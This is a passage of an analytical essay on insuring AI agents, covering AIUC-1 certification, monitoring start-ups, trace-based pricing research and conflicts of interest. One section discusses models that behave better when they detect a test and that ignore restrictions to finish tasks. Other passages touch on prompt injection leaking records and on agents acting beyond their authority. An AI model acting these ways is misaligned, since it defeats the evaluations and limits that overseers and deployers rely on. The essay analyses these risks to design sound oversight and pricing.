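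ElevenLabs' customers choose their own agents' instructions, connect them to their own tools and data, and decide when a call should go to a human. One customer may build an agent that reads out opening hours, and another may build one that changes bank details. Both agents use the same tested platform, but the second could do far more damage.

The platform's certificate does not cover each of these agents. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform start "up to 75% of the way" to certification, and that customers can then certify their own. Limebear gives the example of Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website that certified the voice agent handling its property enquiries. Certification took four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time.

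Seventy-five per cent of 51 requirements is about 38, which leaves at least 13 for the customer. This count gives every requirement equal weight, but those 13 could account for most of the risk. Encryption and protection against overloading can be the same for every agent on a platform, but a safe limit on payments depends on what the business does.

AIUC makes much the same distinction. It told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use of AI "is appropriately configured and controlled". It also recommended that banks reassess an agent after any important change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds. But under AIUC-1, a document dividing security duties between the platform and the business using it is optional. Without one, a business could easily assume that the platform's certificate covers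 more than it does.

Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs appears to have published anything showing whether a premium depends on the settings of an individual customer's agent. AIUC says safer systems get better terms, which could mean that it bases prices on detailed test results, or only that it covers agents that pass and refuses those that fail.

ElevenLabs would be well placed to supply the missing information because its customers build their agents on its platform. It could tell an insurer when a customer connects a payment tool or stops sending difficult calls to a human, much as Tesla tells Lemonade which miles its software drove. The insurer could then charge each customer separately, but it would have to trust ElevenLabs, which wants its customers to keep building agents.

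### A pass mark compared with a graded price

Suppose the refund retailer can earn a certificate by capping refunds. The cap costs nothing and reduces the loss from $1 million to $900,000, while the yearly chance of a loss stays at 2%. Human sign-off still costs $15,000 a year and has the same effect as before. The insurer adds its usual 40% loading.

| | No cap | Cap only | Cap and human sign-off |
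|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Premium if the insurer prices each setting | $28,000 | $25,200 | $2,800 |
| That premium plus the cost of sign-off | $28,000 | $25,200 | $17,800 |
| Premium if the insurer checks only the certificate | No cover | $25,200 | $25,200 |
| That premium plus the cost of sign-off | – | $25,200 | $40,200 |

The bottom two rows assume that most certified retailers do only what the standard requires, so the insurer bases its price on those retailers. The certificate gives the retailer a good reason to add the cap, because the retailer can't buy insurance otherwise. But sign-off costs $15,000 and doesn't lower the premium. Under a graded price, sign-off would save the retailer $7,400 a year overall. A single price for all certified companies also causes adverse selection, because those with sign-off pay far too much for their risk and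 may drop their cover.

A pass mark has some advantages. The insurer doesn't need to know how much each control is worth, which helps when it has so few claims to learn from. Refusing cover can also have more effect than offering a small discount, as with multi-factor authentication in cyber insurance. And a business customer can understand a certificate more easily than a premium it never sees.

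AIUC could make sign-off mandatory for every agent that handles money, and the retailer in the table would adopt it. But a retailer with a tenth of the risk might have to spend $5,000 on sign-off to prevent $1,600 in expected losses. If premiums instead depended on which precautions a customer took, that retailer could decline sign-off. An insurer could combine the two approaches by requiring cheap precautions from everyone and giving discounts for expensive ones.

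### Harbor and continuous monitoring

Some newer companies propose to watch agents more closely. Harbor, another San Francisco start-up, launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million in funding. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor finds every agent a company runs and measures the risk of each. It checks each decision against the company's own rules, blocks any that break them, and insures the risk that remains. It measures the risk again whenever an agent's model, tools or data change.

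This would solve the problem of a retailer changing its settings the day after a test. Harbor's co-founder Jesús Santos said that, at the current pace of change, assessing the risk at a specific point in time "seems useless". That goes too far, since a quarterly test can still find weaknesses that nobody knew about. But Harbor would probably notice much sooner if the retailer gave its agent access to a new payment tool.

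Blocking can also prevent losses without any change in the premium. Harbor points out that an agent may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. If a refund agent wrongly pays $200 to each of 5,000 customers, the retailer loses $1 million. A rule that stops the agent after 50 unusual refunds would limit the loss to $10,000. But Harbor enforces the customer's own rules, so the retailer must have set such a limit beforehand.

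Harbor's launch announcement gives no prices, limits or exclusions, and doesn't specify whether a new measurement changes the premium during the policy or only at renewal. If the premium stays fixed for a year, a deployer that makes its agent riskier in February may pay nothing extra until the following January, even if Harbor monitors the agent closely.

Hinton reports that Harbor also wants to put its own money behind the remaining risk. This should give it a strong reason to measure carefully. But ten losses of $1 million would use up everything it has raised, so it will probably need a larger insurer or reinsurer to cover many customers.

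Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* describes Klaimee, a third San Francisco start-up, which scores each agent before insuring it. A score could support graded prices more easily than a certificate does, if the premium depends on the score. Klaimee's cover consists of insurance-backed performance warranties, according to FinTech Global's *Klaimee lands $5.5m to insure autonomous AI agents*. Such a warranty would suit a company that wants to reassure buyers of its agents.

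### Cowbell's policy for small firms

Cowbell announced a separate AI policy for small and medium-sized US businesses in November 2026 and plans to sell it from January 1, 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy may pay after an "AI Incident". This includes cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, discriminates, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or is manipulated.

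The policy can cover the firm's own losses as well as claims against it. The losses include money the agent wrongly paid out that could not be recovered, the cost of correcting bad output, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. They can also include charges that thieves run up with the firm's stolen access keys. The claims can be for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage.

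This coverage is much broader than an ordinary cyber policy designed for break-ins. It might also appeal to small firms that have little reason to insure against harm to others, because they would notice at once if an agent gave away their money. The launch announcement does not give the limits, exclusions, prices or questions Cowbell will ask applicants. Without the questions, readers cannot tell whether a firm with human sign-off will pay less than one without it.

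A deployer's settings may still affect what it can claim, and depending on the final wording, setting clear limits may make it easier to claim. Suppose a retailer's agent pays a $5,000 refund to someone who isn't entitled to it. If the retailer requires approval for refunds above $500 and the agent skipped this step, the loss looks like an AI Incident. If the retailer lets the agent pay any amount, the agent has stayed within its authority, and the retailer must show that the refund counts as an inaccurate output or resulted from manipulation.

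That would give firms a reason to set limits, but not necessarily to make them work. A retailer could write an approval rule, enforce it badly, and file a claim every time the agent ignored it. Cowbell would need to check the rule before selling the policy, or reduce the payout for customers that knew it was failing.

### Conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this the most important structural problem, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC made its tests stricter, it would issue fewer certificates and have fewer insurance customers.

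Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The description of zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, similarly argues that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated.

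How much the insurance discourages AIUC from certifying doubtful agents depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose certifying such an agent would earn AIUC $10,000 in fees, and the agent's expected losses and other costs exceed its premium by $20,000. AIUC would turn the agent away if it had to bear the whole shortfall. If it bore a quarter, it would lose $5,000 on the insurance but still gain $5,000 overall. AIUC's actual share does not seem to be public. Since partner insurers back the policies, they may bear most of the losses.

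Those insurers have their own reason to demand strict tests, and they can stop working with AIUC if claims are too high. But serious claims may take years to accumulate, and until then the insurers will depend heavily on AIUC's own results. Lemonade has the same difficulty with Tesla's safety figures. The insurers' financial stake also protects other people only from harms the insurers would have to pay for. If a policy excludes discrimination, for example, the insurer loses nothing when a certified agent discriminates, even though the certificate may have persuaded a business to use that agent.

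Outside auditors provide another check. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says that the firm, the first authorised auditor, doesn't sell advice to the companies it assesses. Schellman now has competitors, including the British standards body BSI (BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), which makes AIUC less dependent on one firm. But the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, and Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business. He has seen promises of "fast and easy" audits damage the credibility of SOC 2, an older type of report on how companies protect data.

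Auditors may also help prepare the evidence they judge. According to Sensiba, companies work with an accredited auditor throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. Some of this is unavoidable, since an auditor has to explain what is missing. But an auditor that has spent weeks helping a company pass may be reluctant to fail it.

AIUC runs the technical tests, so a company cannot shop around for easier ones in the same way. As long as AIUC is strict, the tests limit the damage a lenient auditor can do. They help less with requirements that a company can meet with documents. For the risk that someone uses an agent to help build a chemical or biological weapon, for example, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results.

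AIUC also has ties to companies with an interest in the outcome of certification. ElevenLabs helps write the rules for voice agents, and one of AIUC's investors is Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models run many of the agents that might seek certification. Neither fact shows that AIUC has weakened its standard. ElevenLabs knows a good deal about how voice agents fail, and anaesthetists wrote good standards for their own profession, although unlike AIUC they did not also sell the insurance.

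AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says its certificate should never replace the judgement of banks and their supervisors. It also warns that relying on a few testing companies can become "a source of correlated false confidence". A weakness that its tests miss could therefore cause correlated losses among certified agents. AIUC could answer many of the objections by publishing the pass rates and its share of the losses, and by letting a partner insurer choose the auditor.

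### Companies that avoid the tests

AIUC-1 is voluntary, so reckless companies can skip certification, much as riskier drivers tended to avoid monitoring. This is good for AIUC's insurers but bad for oversight, because the deployers that most need discipline are never tested.

If certification were cheap and everyone looked for it, avoiding the test would become a warning sign. The safest companies would certify first, and buyers would then suspect the rest, so the next safest would certify too. Zeltser thinks demand from buyers is the clearest reason to seek the certificate. This pressure should work well on companies that sell agents to banks or hospitals, whose security staff routinely question suppliers.

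It will work much less well on the refund retailer. Shoppers do not ask which certificate a shop's refund agent holds, and most would not know what the certificate meant. The retailer would need the certificate mainly to get insurance, which it has little reason to buy while it still has silent cover.

A company that does apply can still choose what to submit. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. But a company that mainly wanted a badge for its website could certify a harmless question-answering agent and leave out the one that moves money.

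Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. An insurer should do the same and write the answers into the policy, so that the policy covers only the agent AIUC tested. Otherwise a company could have its safest agent tested to get a low price, then use the same policy to cover a more dangerous one.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

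A test can also mislead when everyone involved is honest. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average about 417 for each of the 14 risk categories. An agent that fails 0.7% of the time would pass all 417 tests in a category about once in 20 attempts. If the agent handled 10,000 similar situations a year, it would make about 70 mistakes.

Very rare disasters are even harder to find. If the refund agent handles 50,000 requests a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a large loss, that is one such loss per 2.5 million requests on average, so testing a few thousand ordinary requests would almost certainly reveal nothing. AIUC uses hostile scenarios partly for this reason, since a skilled attacker may expose in an afternoon what normal use would take 50 years to expose. But the insurer then has to estimate how often real attackers will try the same thing, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

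Some models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety published in November 2026, describes signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2% of difficult cases in real use, but in only 0.2% when it detects a test. If it detects half the tests, its measured failure rate will be 1.1%. If it detects nine in ten, the measured rate will be 0.38%, less than a fifth of the true rate, and an insurer that relied on it would charge far too little.

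The problem should be smaller for failures that the model can't control. A model that confuses two customers' records because it can't tell them apart will probably do so in a test as well. Awareness of being tested matters more when a model could behave well but sometimes doesn't, for example when it ignores a restriction in order to finish a task.

AIUC tests the company's production system, which is more realistic than testing the model alone. Testers could make the tests more realistic still by disguising their scenarios as ordinary calls and spreading them over several weeks. They could also compare the results with real calls, since ElevenLabs says its platform can automatically evaluate every call and flag departures from the rules. If agents broke a rule much more often with real callers than with AIUC's testers in similar situations, an insurer would know not to trust the test for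 that risk.

Controls outside the model are easier to test reliably. If the payment system rejects any refund above $500, it will do so even if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. An insurer can therefore have more confidence in a low premium based on a hard limit than in one based on the agent's good behaviour during a test.

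## Pricing an agent by its settings and action logs

A certificate shows that an agent passed an audit, but an insurer that wants to charge less for human sign-off, or more for a new payment tool, also has to put a dollar value on each. Three papers from June and July 2026 suggest how. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that relies heavily on test results, Zhu would rate an agent by the authority its deployer has given it, and Xu and colleagues calculate prices from traces, the recorded sequences of an agent's tool calls and messages.

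### A formula that uses tests in place of claims

Trout and colleagues set out this schematic formula:

*Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

The expected loss is the average cost of an incident (severity) times the chance of an incident per unit of use (probability) times the amount of use (exposure). The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's set-up, the deployer's industry and the risk of correlated losses. The final division adds the insurer's profit, so with a 10% margin, $90 of costs becomes a $100 premium.

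If the refund agent acts alone, handles 50,000 requests a year and causes one $1 million loss per 2.5 million requests, the expected annual loss is $1 million × 1/2,500,000 × 50,000, or $20,000. If the insurer leaves the specification and sector terms at 1, adds 26% for accumulation risk and keeps 10% of the premium as margin, the premium is $28,000, the same as under the flat 40% loading used earlier.

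Because the formula multiplies its terms, errors in those terms multiply too. An insurer that overestimated each of the six terms in the numerator by 20% would charge almost three times the right price.

Insurers normally estimate severity and probability from past claims. For severity, Trout and colleagues suggest using data from similar incidents that did not involve AI, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. They would also use red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. If skilled testers never get a refund agent to pay out more than $5,000, the insurer has some reason to assume a smaller worst case.

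To estimate the probability of a loss, insurers would use performance evaluations, which measure how often an agent fails under normal conditions. Suppose an agent that answers billing questions makes a costly mistake in 12 of 10,000 realistic tests, and each mistake costs $80 on average. If the agent answers 50,000 questions a year, the insurer would expect 60 mistakes and $4,800 of losses, an estimate that requires no data on past claims.

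Tests also have an advantage over claims records because they measure the agent as it is now. Two agents that run on the same model can fail at very different rates, and an industry average would hide the difference. But like AIUC's tests, these tests can miss rare disasters and can mislead if a model detects that it is being tested.

Trout and colleagues give standard benchmarks a smaller role. An insurer can use them to compare models and spot trends, but can learn little from them about a particular deployment. For systems of several agents working together, they recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately corrupt one agent's output and check whether the others catch the error or spread it.

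### The settings an insurer would rate

A deployer's configuration affects the price through the specification term. Trout and colleagues list many questions for underwriters, as well as data that model providers could supply. The table matches some of the main settings with the data that would help an insurer check them.

| Setting | Lower risk | Higher risk | What a model provider could report |
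|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Recommends an action | Carries it out | How often the agent takes high-impact actions |
| Tools | Looks up records | Moves money or runs code | Which tools it calls, how often and in what order |
| Human approval | Someone checks first | Nobody does | Whether approval steps occur when they should |
| Filters | On | Off | Whether the provider's filter is on, and how often it blocks a request |
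| Scope | One narrow job | Open-ended work | Whether its answers are moving into new subjects |

They would also ask who in the company manages AI risk and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which says an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An agent that could do all three might read a malicious message, look up confidential records and send them to the attacker.

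The refund agent breaks this rule because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and pays out money. Human sign-off on large payments largely solves the problem, because the agent then only proposes those payments and a person makes them. The retailer could instead have the agent work from a fixed form with no free text, which would remove most of the untrusted material but make the agent less useful.

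Two safeguards with the same purpose can also deserve different discounts. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions may miss a cleverly worded one. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price such filters differently from CaMeL, a design that separates the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that text in a customer's message cannot redirect the agent.

An insurer must avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If testers measured the refund agent with sign-off on, the expected loss of $2,000 already reflects the benefit of sign-off. A further 50% discount for it would make the policy too cheap. The specification term makes more sense for features that tests capture badly, such as whether the deployer can quickly restore an earlier version of its agent.

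Trout and colleagues do not propose values for these adjustments, which are the hardest part of the formula to set. They expect insurers to start with frequent, labour-intensive audits to learn which controls reduce losses, and only later to rely mainly on data from model and cloud providers.

### What providers could report, and what deployers would rather keep private

Model providers already hold much of the information an insurer needs. Besides the data in the table, they could report the model version, how often the deployer replaces its access keys, and how heavily it uses the model. Usage is a better measure of exposure than company revenue. A large retailer that uses an agent only to summarise internal documents may be a much smaller risk than a small retailer whose agents serve every customer.

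However, a provider sees only what passes through its own systems. If the retailer's payment software requires a manager's approval for large refunds, the provider may know that the agent requested a payment but not whether anyone approved it. The insurer would also need a connection to the payment software.

Traces can also reveal sensitive information about a business and its customers. A refund agent's trace might contain names, complaints and order histories, along with the instructions that determine which refunds it grants. A fraudster could exploit those instructions. The customers, like GM's drivers, may not know that an insurer could read their data.

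Trout and colleagues discuss this only briefly. They suggest that providers share anonymised, aggregate data about an agent's answers, and that underwriters reward companies for sharing summary test scores. They acknowledge that giving testers deeper access creates security problems, but think insurers should offer meaningfully lower premiums in return for it.

Summaries of action logs may be enough for pricing. A provider or payment company could report that a human approved 99.8% of refunds above $500, without disclosing any of the refunds. After a loss, the insurer would need much more detail. Zhu drafts a policy clause requiring the deployer to preserve prompts, tool traces, access logs and approval records where reasonably available, but warns that insurers must allow for privacy law, legal privilege and limits on sending data abroad. It would be sensible for the deployer to keep the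 full traces, send the insurer only summaries, and share the relevant traces with it when making a claim. An independent auditor could check a sample of the traces in the meantime.

### How much authority the agent has

Zhu arranges AI systems on a scale of increasing autonomy. Assistive systems only write text or code. Tool-enabled copilots can look things up and prepare actions, but a human approves the important ones. Autonomous digital agents carry out actions themselves. The next two levels are groups of agents that divide up work and agents that control physical equipment, such as robots or industrial machinery.

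The most important boundary on this scale is between producing information and changing the outside world. A chatbot's bad advice can cause a loss only if someone acts on it, while an agent with access to a bank account can cause one directly. If a person had to approve every payment, the refund agent would move back across this boundary, from an autonomous agent to a copilot.

An insurer that used only this scale would misjudge risk. The scale ranks a team of agents that summarises internal documents above a single agent that trades shares, although the trading agent could lose far more money. Zhu therefore also wants insurers to rate specific permissions, including the power to make payments, contact outsiders, change live software and approve or refuse important decisions.

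Zhu's pricing framework has five layers of evidence. These permissions belong to the first, an inventory of what the agent does and what it can affect. An underwriter would then assess the deployer's controls, work through a library of possible accidents, estimate their cost from comparable claims in other kinds of insurance, and map the suppliers that many customers share. For the refund agent, the library might include a wave of fraudulent claims and a faulty model update, and the underwriter might estimate their cost from records of payment fraud.

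This is a good checklist, but Zhu gives no weights for the layers or permissions, so two careful underwriters could follow it and quote very different premiums.

### Scoring the actions in a trace

Xu and colleagues come closest to an actual price. They price an episode, which consists of one customer, one task and the trace of what the agent did. They argue that neither the model nor the trace alone is enough to set a price, because the same command might be harmless on a test database and ruinous on a bank's live one.

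The software sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, paying or deleting. It then scores the action for irreversibility, reach (how many files, records or people it could affect), uncertainty, timing, and attribution (how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss). Fixed rules set the scores, so a customer can inspect and dispute them more easily than scores from another AI model.

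*Action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution)*

Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0, so its overall score is 0. Editing a file with a saved version history gets 0.10, sending an email 0.80, completing a payment 0.90 and permanently deleting something 1.00. The weights depend on the kind of work. Reach counts most in coding, where one edit can affect many systems, and attribution counts most in finance.

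The trace's overall score, *R*, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the highest-scoring fifth of actions. The second part keeps a long series of harmless steps from hiding one dangerous step. A curve then converts the score into a chance of failure:

*Chance of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R))*

Xu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that repairs software and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score 0. The software edit scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621, partly because the agent did not try the change on a copy first. The estimated chance of failure starts at 4.7%, rises to about 23% when the agent changes the database, and ends at 22%.

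The result is sensitive to how many actions are counted. The formula averages the highest-scoring fifth of the actions, which is two out of ten, but the worked example uses only the database change. Averaging the two highest scores would reduce the final chance of failure from 22% to 13%, below the 15% threshold that triggers the example's automatic alert.

To get from a failure to an expected claim, the insurer applies the terms of the policy:

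*Expected claim = chance of failure × attribution × insurer's share × average payout after the deductible and limit*

Suppose a failure has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $50,000. The policy has a $2,000 deductible, and the insurer covers the rest of the loss, which is below the policy limit. If the attribution score is 0.75, the expected claim is 10% × 0.75 × $48,000, or $3,600.

The attribution score makes sense for predicting claims, but it could reward bad record-keeping. A deployer whose logs are too poor to show what its agent did would get a lower score, and so a lower expected claim and premium, even though the agent was just as likely to harm someone. An insurer could prevent this by making good logs a condition of cover, as Zhu proposes.

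### From expected loss to a premium

Xu and colleagues then calculate the premium as:

*Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95*

CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. θ (theta) is an ordinary loading on the expected loss, and λ (lambda) sets how much the insurer charges for the risk of a very bad outcome.

The refund agent acting alone causes a $1 million loss in 2% of years. The worst 5% of years are therefore that 2% plus another 3% with no loss, so the average loss across them is $400,000. The table uses θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.02.

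| | Agent acts alone | A human signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| CVaR95 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.2 × expected loss | $24,000 | $2,400 |
| 0.02 × CVaR95 | $8,000 | $800 |
| Premium | $32,000 | $3,200 |

Sign-off reduces the premium by $28,800 and costs $15,000, so the retailer would turn it on. Spread over 50,000 requests, the premium is 64 cents per request without sign-off and about 6 cents with it.

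The CVaR95 term only adds a flat 60% loading when the chance of a loss is below 5%, because CVaR95 is then exactly 20 times the expected loss. An agent with a 0.1% chance of losing $20 million would therefore pay the same $32,000 as the refund agent, although its insurer would need far more capital. Averaging over the worst 0.5% of outcomes instead would distinguish the two, giving $1 million for the refund agent and $4 million for the other.

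The choice of λ also has a large effect. Xu and colleagues use a θ of 0.05 and a λ of 0.3 in their database example. Those values would raise the refund agent's premium to about $141,000, or seven times its expected loss, which few retailers would pay. Even so, in their simulations, premiums with a λ of 0.3 covered the insurer's claims and administrative costs only 23.8% of the time. A λ of 1 raised that to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance. A real insurer with that protection could charge less, but would have to pay for it.

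### What the experiments found

No insurer has a large file of closed claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues combined several sources of evidence.

| Data | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 synthetic episodes | Average pricing error | Fell from $17,700 to $569 |
| 1,000 real coding traces | CVaR95 when risky actions trigger controls | Fell by 72% |
| 5,000 real coding traces | How well the risk score predicts failure | AUC of 0.637 |
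| 300 real coding traces | Labels that expert review left unchanged | 295 |

The $17,700 error comes from charging every user of the same AI product one price. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. Basing each episode's price on its trace and the customer removed most of the error.

AUC measures how well a score ranks cases. An AUC of 0.637 means that, in a random pair of one failed and one successful task, the failed task has the higher risk score about 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect score 100%. The risk score is better than chance but far from reliable. A simple statistical model based only on which tools the agent had used did slightly better, at 0.658, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tools reached 0.676.

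Xu and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy because an insurer can explain the score to a customer. This is reasonable when the customer can change the setting that raised the price. But the test measured whether the agent failed its coding task, which is only loosely related to whether it caused an insured loss. An agent can fail without damaging anything, or finish its task but delete important files along the way.

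The relationship may even reverse in customer service, where Xu and colleagues found in a small test that agents could fail by doing too little. A refund agent that wrongly refuses a customer takes no irreversible action, so its action log looks safe. They suggest recalibrating the curve for each kind of work, but that won't make these refusals expensive to insure if the customers never file claims.

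The expert review was also a lenient test, because the reviewer started from suggested labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch. The reviewer found the stated reason for the loss fully convincing in 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the review supports the direction of the labels but does not establish their dollar amounts.

### Is the pricing result circular?

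The fall from $17,700 to $569 is the most striking result, but probably the least informative about real insurance. To create each synthetic episode, Xu and colleagues drew a hidden chance of failure and generated most of the action scores from it, with some random noise. They set the correct price by multiplying the hidden chance by an average loss for that kind of task. The pricing method therefore had to recover the chance of failure from scores that were largely noisy copies of it.

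The method did not use data on whether an episode had actually failed, so this is not data leakage in the usual sense. But the simulation assumes that traces contain good information about future losses, which is what an insurer most needs to find out. In the synthetic data, the ranking of estimated risks had a correlation of 0.948 with the true ranking. The AUC of 0.637 on real traces is a different measure, but it suggests a much weaker connection between traces and outcomes.

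The actions in the coding traces are real, but the customers, the value of their assets and the size of each loss came from rules. When Xu and colleagues set prices using one set of customer types and tested them on another, the average error still fell by 69% for financial customers and by more than 90% for the others. This shows that the method isn't just memorising customer types. But the prices and losses still depend on much of the same information, so the test mostly shows that one set of rules can reproduce another.

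The experiment shows how unfair a single price could be if losses vary as much as the rules assume. Xu and colleagues present the results as a comparison of pricing methods and warn against using them as final rates.

A retailer's own accounts could provide a better test. An insurer could set prices from the refund agent's traces in January, then compare those prices with the bad refunds the retailer had written off by December. The insurer would learn little about million-dollar losses from one retailer, but it would learn whether traces with high scores are followed by larger losses.

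### An accurate price may prevent nothing

In the simulations, better pricing alone did not change CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, because it affected who paid for the losses but did not prevent any. CVaR95 fell only when the software used the trace to send a risky action for review, or to run it in an isolated environment, before the agent could complete it.

This finding results partly from the simulation's design, because the simulated customers could not respond to their premiums. In the refund example, an accurate price does prevent losses, because it leads the retailer to turn on sign-off. The simulation better represents cases where the deployer ignores the price or receives the bill after the agent has acted.

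Xu and colleagues would intervene whenever the expected reduction in claims exceeds the cost of intervening. They assume that a customer-support review costs $45. If 3% of refund requests are fraudulent and a reviewer would catch them all, checking a $2,000 refund prevents $60 of expected losses, which is more than the review costs, but checking a $200 refund prevents only $6.

On the coding traces, this rule sent 18.8% of episodes for review or other controls and reduced CVaR95 by 72%, to about $3,100. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of episodes and reduced CVaR95 only to about $5,000. A panel of AI reviewers did as well as the rule but flagged 51.3% of episodes. The researchers applied the controls to recorded traces, not live agents, and assumed how much of each loss an intervention would have prevented, so the 72% reduction depends partly on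 that assumption.

The rule also compares the cost of review with claims, which may be much smaller than the harm. If only half the damage from a bad $2,000 payment leads to a claim, the insurer's expected saving falls to $30, and the software lets the payment through without a $45 review, even though the review would be worth its cost if everyone's losses were counted.

Review can be far cheaper than insurance. For the database change, Xu and colleagues calculate an expected loss of $6,453 and a premium of $12,324 for a single task. They put the cost of an engineer's review at $80. The review would pay for itself if it removed just over 1% of the expected loss, so a sensible deployer would treat the premium as a reason to have an engineer review the change first.

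### Why the agent needs a narrow role

The method works only for an agent with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. Xu and colleagues support this condition with a theorem about how many episodes an insurer needs before traces reliably improve its prices. Leaving out some smaller terms, the number grows in proportion to:

*B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²*

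Here *B* is the largest possible loss, *R* is the upper limit on the size of the measurements taken from each trace (not the risk score above), *d* is the number of those measurements, and *Δ* is how much of the variation in losses the customer and trace information explains. If the largest possible loss doubles and nothing else changes, the insurer needs 16 times as many episodes.

A narrow role keeps *d* small. If an insurer tracks 10 features of each action and the agent takes at most 20 actions per task, *d* is at most 200. With 50 features and 400 actions, it could be 20,000, and the insurer might need 100 times as many episodes. *d* has no obvious limit for an agent that can use any tool for any purpose.

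Xu and colleagues argue that if an insurer compressed a general-purpose agent's traces into a few numbers, neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could tell which activities the premium covered. They exclude open-ended exploration and agents that create their own goals.

The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent and come from the same unchanging source. A model update changes the source, and a shared failure affects many customers at once, so their episodes are not independent. Even a large number of traces may provide little information about rare losses. The refund agent produces 50,000 traces a year, but only one serious loss in 50 years.

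The condition would also help oversight, because a deployer that wants this kind of insurance would have to decide what its agent may do and keep it within those limits. That would make the agent safer before anyone calculated a premium. But the agents with the broadest powers, which may need such limits most, would remain outside the insurance system.

### Settings that change after the quote

A price based on past traces is accurate only if the agent keeps working the same way, and Zhu warns of moral hazard once a company has cover. If the retailer removed sign-off a month after getting its $3,200 quote, it would save $13,750 in staff time over the rest of the year, while the insurer's expected claims would rise from $2,000 to $18,500.

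Zhu's draft clauses would cover only the agents, tools and permissions listed in the policy. The deployer would have to notify the insurer of any change that materially increases the risk, such as removing an approval step or connecting a new tool. But the clauses should not penalize routine updates, and a deployer that makes a minor mistake should get a chance to correct it. Xu and colleagues are stricter in one respect. They suggest that moving a general coding agent into medical, financial or legal decisions without the insurer's agreement should void the cover or change its terms. Voiding a policy can leave people harmed by the agent without compensation, so a higher premium from the day of the change would often be fairer.

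The premium could also change while the agent works. Xu and colleagues describe an index that rises and falls with the estimated chance of failure. In the database example, it would rise almost fivefold when the agent changed the live data. Because a customer might stop the agent just before a risky step and restart it to reset the index, they would base the bill on the risk at the time of the alert.

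Pricing an agent by its settings and logs doesn't help if human approval stays switched on but stops catching errors. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the insurance broker Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. A reviewer who has seen thousands of good refunds may stop paying attention, as a driver supervising Tesla's software may, and the logs will still show a human signature on every refund.

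If the reviewer is attentive only half the time, the retailer's expected loss is about $11,000. The premium formula would then give $17,600, but an insurer that checks only whether sign-off is turned on will keep charging $3,200.

Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how often human reviewers override the agent. A falling override rate is hard to interpret, though, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading. To check, the insurer could have the retailer slip a few made-up fraudulent requests into the queue each week, then base the sign-off discount on how many the reviewer catches.

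## Public regulation of deployers and proposals for compulsory insurance

An insurer can't make anyone buy a policy, however well it prices an agent's settings, and it has no reason to count harm that never leads to a claim. Governments can address both problems by regulating deployers directly or by changing the law so that insurers pay for more of the harm. Legal scholars were debating how to divide this work between governments and insurers long before anyone sold insurance for AI agents.

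### What insurers gain from fewer losses

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than government agencies and courts. Agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and a court hears only what the two sides present. Insurers collect data on all their customers and lose money if they misjudge the risk, whereas an agency doesn't pay for the accidents that a bad rule allows. Competition should also favour an insurer that finds a cheap precaution, because the insurer can require it and still offer a lower price.

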